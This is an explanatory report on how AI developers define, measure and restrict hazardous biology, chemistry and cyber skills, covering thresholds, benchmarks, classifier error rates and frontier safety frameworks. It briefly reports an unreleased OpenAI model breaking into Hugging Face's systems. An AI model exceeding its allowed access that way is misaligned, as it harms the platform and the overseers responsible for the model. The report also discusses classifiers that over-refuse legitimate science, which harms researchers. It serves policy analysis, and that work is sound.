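# How finely to define hazardous skills when restricting AI models

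## What a hazardous-skill taxonomy is and where it is used

Companies that build large AI models restrict what those models will do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, because help that is useful to a scientist or security engineer can also be useful to someone planning an attack. To restrict a skill, a company first has to define it. A request to explain a cell membrane and a request to modify a virus are both "biology", so the company has to decide whether its rule should treat them alike.

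A hazardous-skill taxonomy, the list of categories behind such a rule, defines which of a model's skills, or which kinds of help from it, count as dangerous and how the company treats each. Writing one is hard mainly because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A flat ban on growing pathogens or isolating toxins would have covered both kinds of work.

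### Granularity and breadth

Granularity is the number of distinctions a taxonomy makes within a field, and breadth is how much of the field is restricted. A fine-grained taxonomy can still be used to restrict a lot. If a company divides biology into fifty categories and blocks all but two, it restricts nearly the whole field, while a list with one small category can leave almost everything open.

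In July 2026, Anthropic published a list for cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model, with about 35 entries in four grades: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The list is fairly fine-grained, but how broadly it restricts the model depends on what Anthropic does with each grade. Anthropic intends to block the top two grades entirely for Fable 5, and it blocks a large fraction of the third. The second grade includes penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with the owner's permission. Anthropic expects to block this work until it can better limit access to people it trusts. If it then allowed everything in that grade, the restricted area would shrink a great deal, even though the entries would be unchanged.

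In biology, Anthropic made its distinctions finer and its restriction narrower at the same time. It launched Fable 5 with a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers, which blocked almost all biology queries. When the classifier flags a request or answer, the request goes to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and fallbacks on biology dropped by about 85% in its tests. The finer distinctions made a narrower restriction possible but did not determine how narrow it would be, and requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

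Narrow restriction does not always need a long list. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) say that some models freely give out high-risk biological information while others refuse benign science, and they blame both failures on poor targeting. They propose a test that sorts biological content into only three sets: Catastrophe Avoidance, Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) and Related Biology.

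### Where companies draw the lines

A company defines the boundaries of a hazardous skill in three places: the capability threshold that triggers stronger safeguards, the benchmark that measures the skill, and the rule for which requests to block or which knowledge to remove. OpenAI's documents on its GPT-6 Astra model contain all three, so the model is a convenient example.

A capability threshold applies to a whole model, not to a single request. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its survey, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), describes the usual logic as "if-then": if a model gains an ability that could enable extreme harm, then its developer assesses it more closely and strengthens its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry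 when it can give "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools of 2021 would. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model. This wording may change. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a revision was under way, though OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September.

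In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reasons that a main obstacle for a would-be attacker is practical laboratory skill, above all knowing how to fix a failed experiment. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about lab problems, in addition to outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. Astra scored 55.78% on one set of 322 virology questions, where the cutoff was 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile among peers. Astra passed the cutoff on three of the four sets, and OpenAI put it at the High level as a precaution.

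Developers must still decide which individual requests to allow, because a model that might help a novice make a weapon also helps students with homework. OpenAI does this in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model classifies the answer using a threat taxonomy and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For the general public, the blocks also cover answers that would make dual-use lab work easier, such as help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

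The threshold, the questions and the blocking rule differ in scope. The threshold concerns novices and known threats. The questions compare the model with experts. The blocking rule applies to anyone without special access, including a professor with a fully equipped laboratory. The threshold and the rule both include chemistry, but none of the four question sets covers it. OpenAI uses biology results as the indicator for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

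Some mismatch between thresholds, benchmarks and blocking rules is unavoidable, because a threshold has to describe a harm, a benchmark has to have answers someone can mark, and a blocking rule has to work on the conversation at hand. But moving from one to another requires an assumption that is easy to miss. OpenAI presents the inference from troubleshooting scores to weapon-making as a hypothesis, and adds that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra.

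The lines can also interfere with one another, because a stricter blocking rule can lower a model's raw test score and make it look less capable. Astra scored 63.33% on a set of 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, below the 80% cutoff. Much of the shortfall came from refusals, because OpenAI had trained the model to decline some dual-use questions. OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as correct, which raises the score to 90%.

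A single company may keep more than one list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* groups biological and chemical risks together and puts nuclear and radiological risks in a separate group for further research. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts all four in one category.

The rule itself can act at several points in a model's life. An issue brief on biological safeguards from the Frontier Model Forum lists, among others:

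- data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the training data;
- unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has;
- training the model to refuse;
- classifiers that watch requests and answers;
- verification of users.

A data filter sorts documents, a classifier sorts conversations and a verification scheme sorts people, so a definition written for one does not fit the others well. The choice among them also affects who is restricted. A company can lift a classifier's block for a hospital laboratory, but if it successfully removes knowledge from a model, every user of that model loses access to it.

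Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules. What a classifier blocks in practice can also differ from its published description. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, a 2026 evaluation, found refusals on material that it judged to be well outside the classifier's stated scope.

### What a line can rest on

A company can sort requests by topic, task, uplift or user. Topic is the easiest to check, which is why OpenAI uses it for the fast first stage, but it is also the crudest. A rule based on topic alone treats a pupil's question about how a flu vaccine works like any other question about virology.

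Sorting by task means looking at what the user wants done. Anthropic's list counts fixing a known software flaw as benign, but not writing a program to exploit it. Tasks can also be hard to separate. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of paired requests, includes a request to produce a toxin paired with a request to produce an antitoxin. Both involve cloning a gene and getting cells to make the protein, which is common practice in biology. A filter based on the technique will block both requests or neither, so separating them requires a filter that accounts for what the protein is for.

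Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what other available tools already provide. Anthropic uses uplift to assess requests to find software vulnerabilities. Asking Fable 5 to find a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models can also find it, and Anthropic sees a benefit in letting users find and fix such flaws. A request can be worded identically and still be high-risk if only Fable 5 can find the flaw.

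An uplift test therefore needs a baseline, and companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with the tools and information available now. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which each model in a series adds only a little risk but the total grows considerably.

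The last basis is the user. A tester hired by a hospital to probe its network does much of what an intruder would do, and their requests may look identical. For Anthropic the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier cannot reliably tell this from the text, so the company has to check it separately. Its Cyber Verification Program blocks less of what verified security professionals ask for, and since October 2026 Anthropic has offered three levels of access. Everyday secure programming needs no verification. Such programmes are generally known as trusted access, and the Frontier Model Forum lists friction, loss of privacy and possible sign-ups with stolen identities among their drawbacks.

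In practice, companies mix these bases. OpenAI's system starts with the topic, then considers the kind of help in the answer, and makes some exceptions for vetted users.

### Counting mistakes

A classifier that enforces a line between allowed and restricted requests will make two kinds of mistake, whatever the line is based on. It will block some harmless requests (false positives) and let some harmful ones through (false negatives). Anthropic also defines these terms by scope, so that a false positive is a block on content the rules were not meant to cover. The two definitions give different results when the rules are broad. If a company declares all of virology in scope, blocking a pupil's vaccine question is a false positive by the first definition but not by the second. A broad enough taxonomy could therefore have no false positives by the scope definition while still blocking harmless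 requests.

Two rates summarise a classifier's mistakes: recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, and precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. A classifier that blocks only blatant cases will have high precision but low recall. Both rates can also vary between categories in the same taxonomy, which a single average would hide. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a classifier sorted reports of AI security incidents into a standard list of risks, with precision ranging from 93% for some entries to 13% for another.

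Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 99,900. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so its precision is 95 ÷ 1,094, or just under 9%. The table varies the assumptions one at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Harmful requests per 100,000 | Recall | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Precision |
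|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

Perfect recall barely changes precision, but cutting the rate of wrongful blocks to a tenth raises it more than fivefold. The last row applies the original classifier to a different population, and its precision now looks excellent. This is a reason for caution with any precision figure from a test set in which harmful requests are far more common than in real use.

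A 1% rate of wrongful blocks may also affect some users far more than others, because the 999 blocked requests will fall unevenly across subjects. If 5,000 of the harmless requests are about biology and all the wrongful blocks fall among them, biologists will have about one request in five blocked, and almost no one else will be affected.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. In the first row of the table, the company blocks between ten and eleven harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That can be worthwhile if a single harmful answer might contribute to thousands of deaths and a wrongly blocked user merely gets an answer from a weaker model. It is much harder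 to justify if the harm is modest and the blocked user is an engineer trying to close a security hole.

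## How company safety frameworks define the skills

The number of harmless requests a company should be willing to block depends on how bad the harm could be, and companies define the severity they are concerned with in their safety frameworks. OpenAI limits its *Preparedness Framework* to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also address large-scale harm.

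OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets several criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and an outcome that existing tools could not already produce. The damage must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta uses nearly the same criteria but does not require that the capability be measurable, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence. Much of the less severe misuse falls outside these definitions, though other company rules may still block it.

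The thresholds are short and mostly specify whom the model helps, which weapon or target is involved, and how much of the work the model does. The table condenses the current wording from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Weapon or target | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Gives meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
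| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a regulated or novel biological one | Enables the expert, or completes the full cycle without human intervention |
| Google CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Google CBRN tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | The same four kinds of threat | Creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
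| Meta CB 1 | Actors of low and moderate skill | Known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons | Contributes substantially |
| Meta CB 2 | Highly skilled actors | High-impact weapons equivalent to known agents | Contributes substantially |
| Meta CB 3 | Highly skilled actors | High-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | Contributes substantially |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not specified | Reasonably hardened targets, or operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Removes bottlenecks to scaling, for instance by automation |
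| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody needed beyond setting a goal | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws, or devises and runs novel attacks |
| Google Cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | High-impact cyberattacks | Adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta Cyber 1 | Not specified | Environments with security typical of their class | Substantially lowers the barrier or cost |
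| Meta Cyber 2 | Not specified | Current popular software | Automates discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws |
| Meta Cyber 3 | Not specified | Individuals and organisations | Scales up fraud, extortion and scams |

OpenAI and Meta both use the labels High and Critical, but they define Critical differently. For OpenAI, Critical is a higher level of ability than High. Meta rates a model High if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of Meta's threat scenarios. It rates a model Critical if that danger already arises during development, or if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release. A model that Meta rates Critical may therefore have the same skills as one it rates High, but in circumstances that are harder to make safe.

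### Biology

Most of the biological definitions distinguish both novices from experts and known weapons from novel ones. OpenAI's High level concerns novices and known threats. A model reaches its Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's example is a novel agent comparable to the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A agents, which have high mortality and spread easily. A model is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

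Anthropic draws a similar distinction, with one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). Help with known weapons mainly increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while a novel weapon could make the worst attack much worse because, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) noted, defences such as vaccines would be much weaker or absent.

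Companies disagree more about how to treat experts who want help with known weapons. In 2023 OpenAI rated such help only Medium, a level at which it could release a model. It considered the added risk limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". OpenAI has since deleted the Medium level. Meta's catastrophic scenarios, by contrast, include a well-resourced, highly skilled group producing a high-impact agent. Working scientists are experts too, so a company that counts expert-level help as hazardous will find it harder to avoid restricting their legitimate requests.

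Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led". It begins with a catastrophe, works out scenarios that could lead there, and then identifies the capabilities a model would need to contribute. For CB 1, those capabilities include graduate-level biology and chemistry and the ability to summarise technical material for non-experts, both of which a good tutor has. One strength of starting from outcomes is that Meta does not treat either skill as dangerous in itself, but the resulting definition gives little guidance on which biology questions to block. Outsiders cannot fill in the missing guidance because Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency against security.

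Google's stated method sounds more exact, but its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats names no capabilities. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines each threshold, or Critical Capability Level, as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause that harm. A model that lacks something every path requires cannot complete any of them, so Google treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk. The CBRN level, however, describes a result, which is more expected harm at severe scale from people with low to medium resources. A biologist could not use it to work out which skills would put a model over the threshold.

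In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its critical levels to single out the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. A model at either level needs safeguards and a review of the remaining risk. A model at the critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework now grades severity more finely, but it does not divide the field any further, and one sentence still covers viruses, toxins and radiological devices.

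### How much help is enough

OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" novices to create a known threat, but it does not specify what share of novices a model must help. In a hypothetical trial, 200 people with the relevant background attempt a harmless laboratory task of comparable difficulty. With the tools of 2021, two succeed. If four succeed with the model, it has doubled the success rate, but 98% of people still fail. If 60 succeed, few would dispute that the help is meaningful. Careful evaluators could place the threshold at very different points between four and 60 and defend their choices from the text.

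Google's phrase "expected harm" implies multiplying the number of attempts by the rise in the chance of success and by the harm from each success. With ten attempts, a rise of one percentage point and 5,000 deaths per success, the extra expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 5,000, or 500 deaths. With 100 attempts it is 5,000 deaths, although the model is no more capable. A threshold that fixed only the share of novices would be easier to test but would not account for the number of attempts. Google's wording does account for it, but a developer can only guess that number.

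Developers use their judgement to apply vague skill definitions. OpenAI has leaned towards caution, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under such a rule, vague definitions tend to bring in stronger safeguards earlier, because it is harder to show that a model lacks a loosely described skill.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, puts a number on something else. Its limit is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That is easier to check than uplift, but much depends on which queries are in the test. On a list of 400, a model that answered 19 would pass and one that answered 20 would fail, regardless of whether the answers contained textbook facts or seriously dangerous help. The rate also describes how a model behaves with its safeguards on, whereas the OpenAI, Google and Meta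 thresholds concern what it could contribute without them. A weak model and a very capable one could have the same answer rate and pose quite different risks.

Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in response to a rival's model, but on stricter terms. It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Under both frameworks, a company can restrict a skill less while still classifying it as hazardous.

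### Chemistry and the other weapons

In 2023 OpenAI had a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its High level covered models that would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create any of these threats, or would let an expert develop a novel one.

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the category to "Biological and Chemical". The High level now covers only helping novices create known threats, and novel threats count only at Critical. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories, which hold risks that it studies but does not yet track with High and Critical thresholds. It did so because much of the expertise behind a working nuclear weapon is classified, fissile material is hard to obtain, and a company cannot fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI still builds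 safeguards against high-risk questions about nuclear and radiological weapons.

Chemistry stayed grouped with biology. As OpenAI pointed out in 2023, chemical and biological weapons have less onerous material requirements than nuclear weapons, so wider access to expertise matters more. But the grouping has drawbacks, most obviously for measurement. OpenAI lets biology tests stand in for chemistry tests because biological weapons could do more damage. That justifies spending more effort on testing biology, but not inferring chemical ability from biological ability, because how much damage a weapon could do has no bearing on whether a model can help make it.

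A biological test will trigger safeguards too late if a model is better at chemistry than biology, and may lead the company to restrict chemists because of virology results if the model is worse at chemistry. In 2023, OpenAI explained that it kept cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy separate because abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate, and because separate categories allow specialised tests and tailored safeguards, with less need for "broader, more disruptive actions". The same reasoning would support separating chemistry from biology. However, OpenAI also wanted a compact list for efficiency, and each additional category needs its own experts, tests and thresholds.

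Some of the chemical detail has also dropped out of the definitions. In 2023, OpenAI's Critical level included a model that could complete the full production cycle of a "CBRN threat" by itself. The 2025 version replaces "CBRN threat" with "biological threat". Meta names biological and chemical weapons together in CB 1 and CB 2, but its outcome for novel weapons, CB 3, covers only biology. Both companies may have concluded that novel or automated chemical threats would be less catastrophic. Because neither framework has separate thresholds for chemistry, a reader cannot tell whether either company assessed the chemical danger separately and set it aside, or wrote the definition with biology in mind.

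### Cybersecurity

The cyber thresholds depend less on the attacker's skill than on how much the model does alone and how well defended the target is. Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as High if it removes obstacles that now keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically, or by running a whole attack by itself on a target with reasonably strong defences.

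OpenAI's Critical level also has two alternative criteria. A model equipped with tools meets the first if it can, without a person's help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems in real use. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model meets the second if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

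Several of these terms were more demanding in 2023. OpenAI's first Critical definition required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", and probably no test could show that a model met this standard. The later wording, "many" critical systems, sets a lower and more practical standard. At the High level, OpenAI replaced "high-value exploits against hardened targets" with the looser wording about operationally relevant vulnerabilities.

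The 2023 text also left the discovery of flaws alone out of its lowest level, on the reasoning that the harm came from building and using an exploit. The current High threshold still pairs discovery with exploitation. Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, so a threshold based only on discovery would cover their ordinary, legitimate work.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure of version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* but expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". It also objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify the required level of assurance. At the High level for cyber, OpenAI requires protection against human misuse before release, and also protection against the model's own misaligned actions when the company uses it internally on a large scale. The High level for biology does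 not have the second requirement. If OpenAI sets the cyber threshold too high, both kinds of protection may arrive late.

OpenAI has since applied the Critical definition to GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the definition, after tests in which the model turned previously unknown flaws into working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this conclusion in terms close to the definition's first alternative, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Meeting either alternative is enough, so OpenAI did not have to show that Astra could also plan and run a novel campaign from a single goal.

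OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI scored a model before and after adding safeguards, and would release it only if the second score was Medium or lower. Under version 2, the label describes the model's ability, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a model labeled Critical can be on general release. The label determines how strong the safeguards must be, and if it is Critical, OpenAI must pause further development only until it has specified adequate ones.

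Astra also shows how a narrow threshold can lead to a broader restriction. OpenAI turned the two alternatives almost directly into aims for its safeguards, which are meant to stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from running end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. But it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI at first opened advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers. The restriction is broader than the Critical definition, which doesn't call for restricting ordinary security work, because the definition is difficult to enforce one request at a time.

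Google's cyber definition is much shorter. A model meets it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google doesn't specify the type of attacker, the quality of defence or the degree of automation. This makes the threshold unlikely to become outdated as techniques change, but hard for an outsider to apply. Google's new tracked levels do not cover cyber misuse, so its framework has no named level for cyber skills with significant but less than severe consequences.

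Meta's framework is more concrete, and its "cybersecurity" category covers a different set of skills from OpenAI's. Its first cyber scenario involves an organisation with security typical of its class, so a model can meet the threshold without defeating exceptional defences. In the second, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more on average, and does so at significantly lower cost or in less time. This measure of difficulty makes the threshold easier to test, though evaluators have to estimate how long experts would have taken on flaws that no expert has looked for. The third scenario is fraud on a very large scale, including long-running scams, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern intrusion and exploitation and do not mention fraud.

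### What the law adds

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Google's framework covers similar risks. Meta's covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not manipulation or nuclear weapons.

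The legal document also covers much smaller disasters, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so its financial threshold is more than a hundred times higher.

The document lowers the bar for harm but mostly keeps the same bar for hazardous skills. It sorts models into three tiers. For biology and chemistry, the second and third tiers repeat OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. For cyber, the second tier also follows the High threshold, but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". The original threshold does not specify who the attacker is. OpenAI also describes a lowest tier, which for CBRN includes minor uplift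 to experts. This partly restores the kind of lower grade that the company had deleted from the *Preparedness Framework*.

The CBRN label is likewise broader than the definitions beneath it, because the second and third tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological threats, OpenAI repeats its account of classified information and physical barriers and promises further research with national security officials. A company can thus list a category in a legal document before it has a measurable threshold for every danger in that category.

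### Revisions since August 2026

OpenAI announced its revision of the *Preparedness Framework* on August 18, 2026, shortly after the first warning about Astra and a separate incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin both reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023. That is fair for the Critical level, which keeps some of its original wording, but OpenAI substantially rewrote the High thresholds in 2025.

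The changes OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mainly concern what it does with dangerous models rather than how it defines dangerous skills. The company committed to combining monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. It also wants its safety framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models, which could mean new thresholds, but it proposed none.

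OpenAI's later statements continued in the same direction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, sets out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs, which the company was still working to codify in a framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. By early December, OpenAI appeared not to have published a successor to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 wording remains the current definition of High and Critical.

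## How benchmarks divide the skills

Companies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that someone can mark, to infer whether a model has reached a threshold such as "known biological threats". They cannot check this by letting the model attempt the dangerous task itself. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks are the only biological risk tests that outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time. But each benchmark covers only the part of a field that its designers chose, so two tests of what sounds like the same skill can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

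### WMDP, a broad test from 2024

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At the time, most tests for dangerous knowledge were private and covered only a few routes to harm. An early version has 4,157 questions: 2,225 on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. The published version has 3,668.

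WMDP was designed to test dangerous knowledge without publishing it. Li and colleagues first wrote a threat model for each field, setting out the steps an attacker would take, and then sorted knowledge into three levels. General science is harmless, and a model should keep it. Instructions for a weapon are too dangerous to publish. WMDP's questions cover the specialised knowledge in between: topics that lead up to the dangerous material, lie close to it or form one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The team dropped whatever the experts flagged and took legal advice on US export controls.

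The categories within each field follow the threat models, but they differ greatly in size. Nearly two-thirds of the cyber questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage of most attacks. Only 21 concern reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. A model could get all 21 wrong and lose less than one percentage point of its cyber score, so that score barely reflects skill at reconnaissance.

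Li and colleagues argue that a model that fails the questions probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a model that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also warn that many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data.

A high score may not even require the facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, reports that three models all answered 405 of 1,273 biology questions (32%) correctly from the answer choices alone. Three models guessing independently among four choices would all be right on about one question in 64, or 20 in total. The wording of the choices evidently gave away many of the other answers. Models scored substantially lower on the 868 questions left after all 405 were removed.

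### Biology

The Virology Capabilities Test covers far less of biology than WMDP, but in much more practical detail. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote the test's 322 questions about work in a virology laboratory, with an emphasis on troubleshooting failed experiments. It chose methods with dual-use potential and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

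The test is also much harder to pass by luck. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of success on a question with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance on one with ten. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

SecureBio later wrote separate tests for routine molecular biology, for a few human pathogens of high concern, and for knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The third test has 96 questions with free-form answers. The table gives scores for three OpenAI models that SecureBio tested before release.

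| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology with dual-use potential | 52.0% | not given | 57.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | not given | not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
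| World Class Bio | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on all four tests, apart from one who had answered only two World Class Bio questions, so the division of skills hardly matters for that comparison. It matters a great deal for judging whether Astra is more dangerous than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record on the virology test, roughly matched Sol on human pathogens and did worse on rare expertise. Averaging the three scores would wrongly suggest a small general change.

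SecureBio's scores for Astra leave out the questions the model refused. This avoids mistaking a refusal for ignorance, but it can make models hard to compare. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, and the ones it answered may have been easier.

OpenAI has also divided biology by the stages of making a weapon. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes long-form questions on five of them: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This division can show where a model is weak, which matters because an attacker has to get through every stage. For example, a hypothetical model might get its user through each of four stages 95% of the time, but through the fifth only 10% of the time. Its average would be 78%, but if the stages are independent, the user would complete all five only about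 8% of the time. If the model instead scored 78% at every stage, its average would be the same, but the user would complete all five about 29% of the time.

ChatGPT agent and an earlier model, o3, both scored above 20% at every stage when they could search the web. Both therefore had some knowledge of every stage, but the scores are far from proof that a person could complete one with their help. OpenAI's 2026 tests for its High level no longer include these questions and focus on laboratory troubleshooting.

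Even within troubleshooting, the choice of questions changes the result. OpenAI gave Astra 108 questions about errors in well-known published procedures and 156 about procedures scientists had written up from their own laboratories. Astra scored 41% on the published procedures, below the cutoff of 54%, and 48% on the unpublished ones, above the cutoff of 36%, although one might expect a model trained on published text to find the published procedures easier. Both cutoffs are meant to represent an expert at the 80th percentile, but they come from different groups, of 19 and 12 scientists, and the top fifth of the smaller group is two or three people.

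How a model compares with experts also depends on the kind of expert baseline. The 80% cutoff on OpenAI's 60 hands-on questions is the score someone would get by always giving the experts' most common answer. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, so Astra's raw score of 63.33% is just above that expert's score but well below the cutoff.

All these tests measure what a model knows. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench, which instead tests whether a model can carry out laboratory-related tasks with software tools, including writing code for a laboratory robot. The distinction was important in 2025, when seven outside experts tried ChatGPT agent on potentially dangerous biology and rated it about as good as a subject expert at answering questions, but weaker at completing tasks. It has become less important since, because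 by April 2026 GPT-5.5 and other leading models were beating the median expert on ABC-Bench as well.

### Cybersecurity

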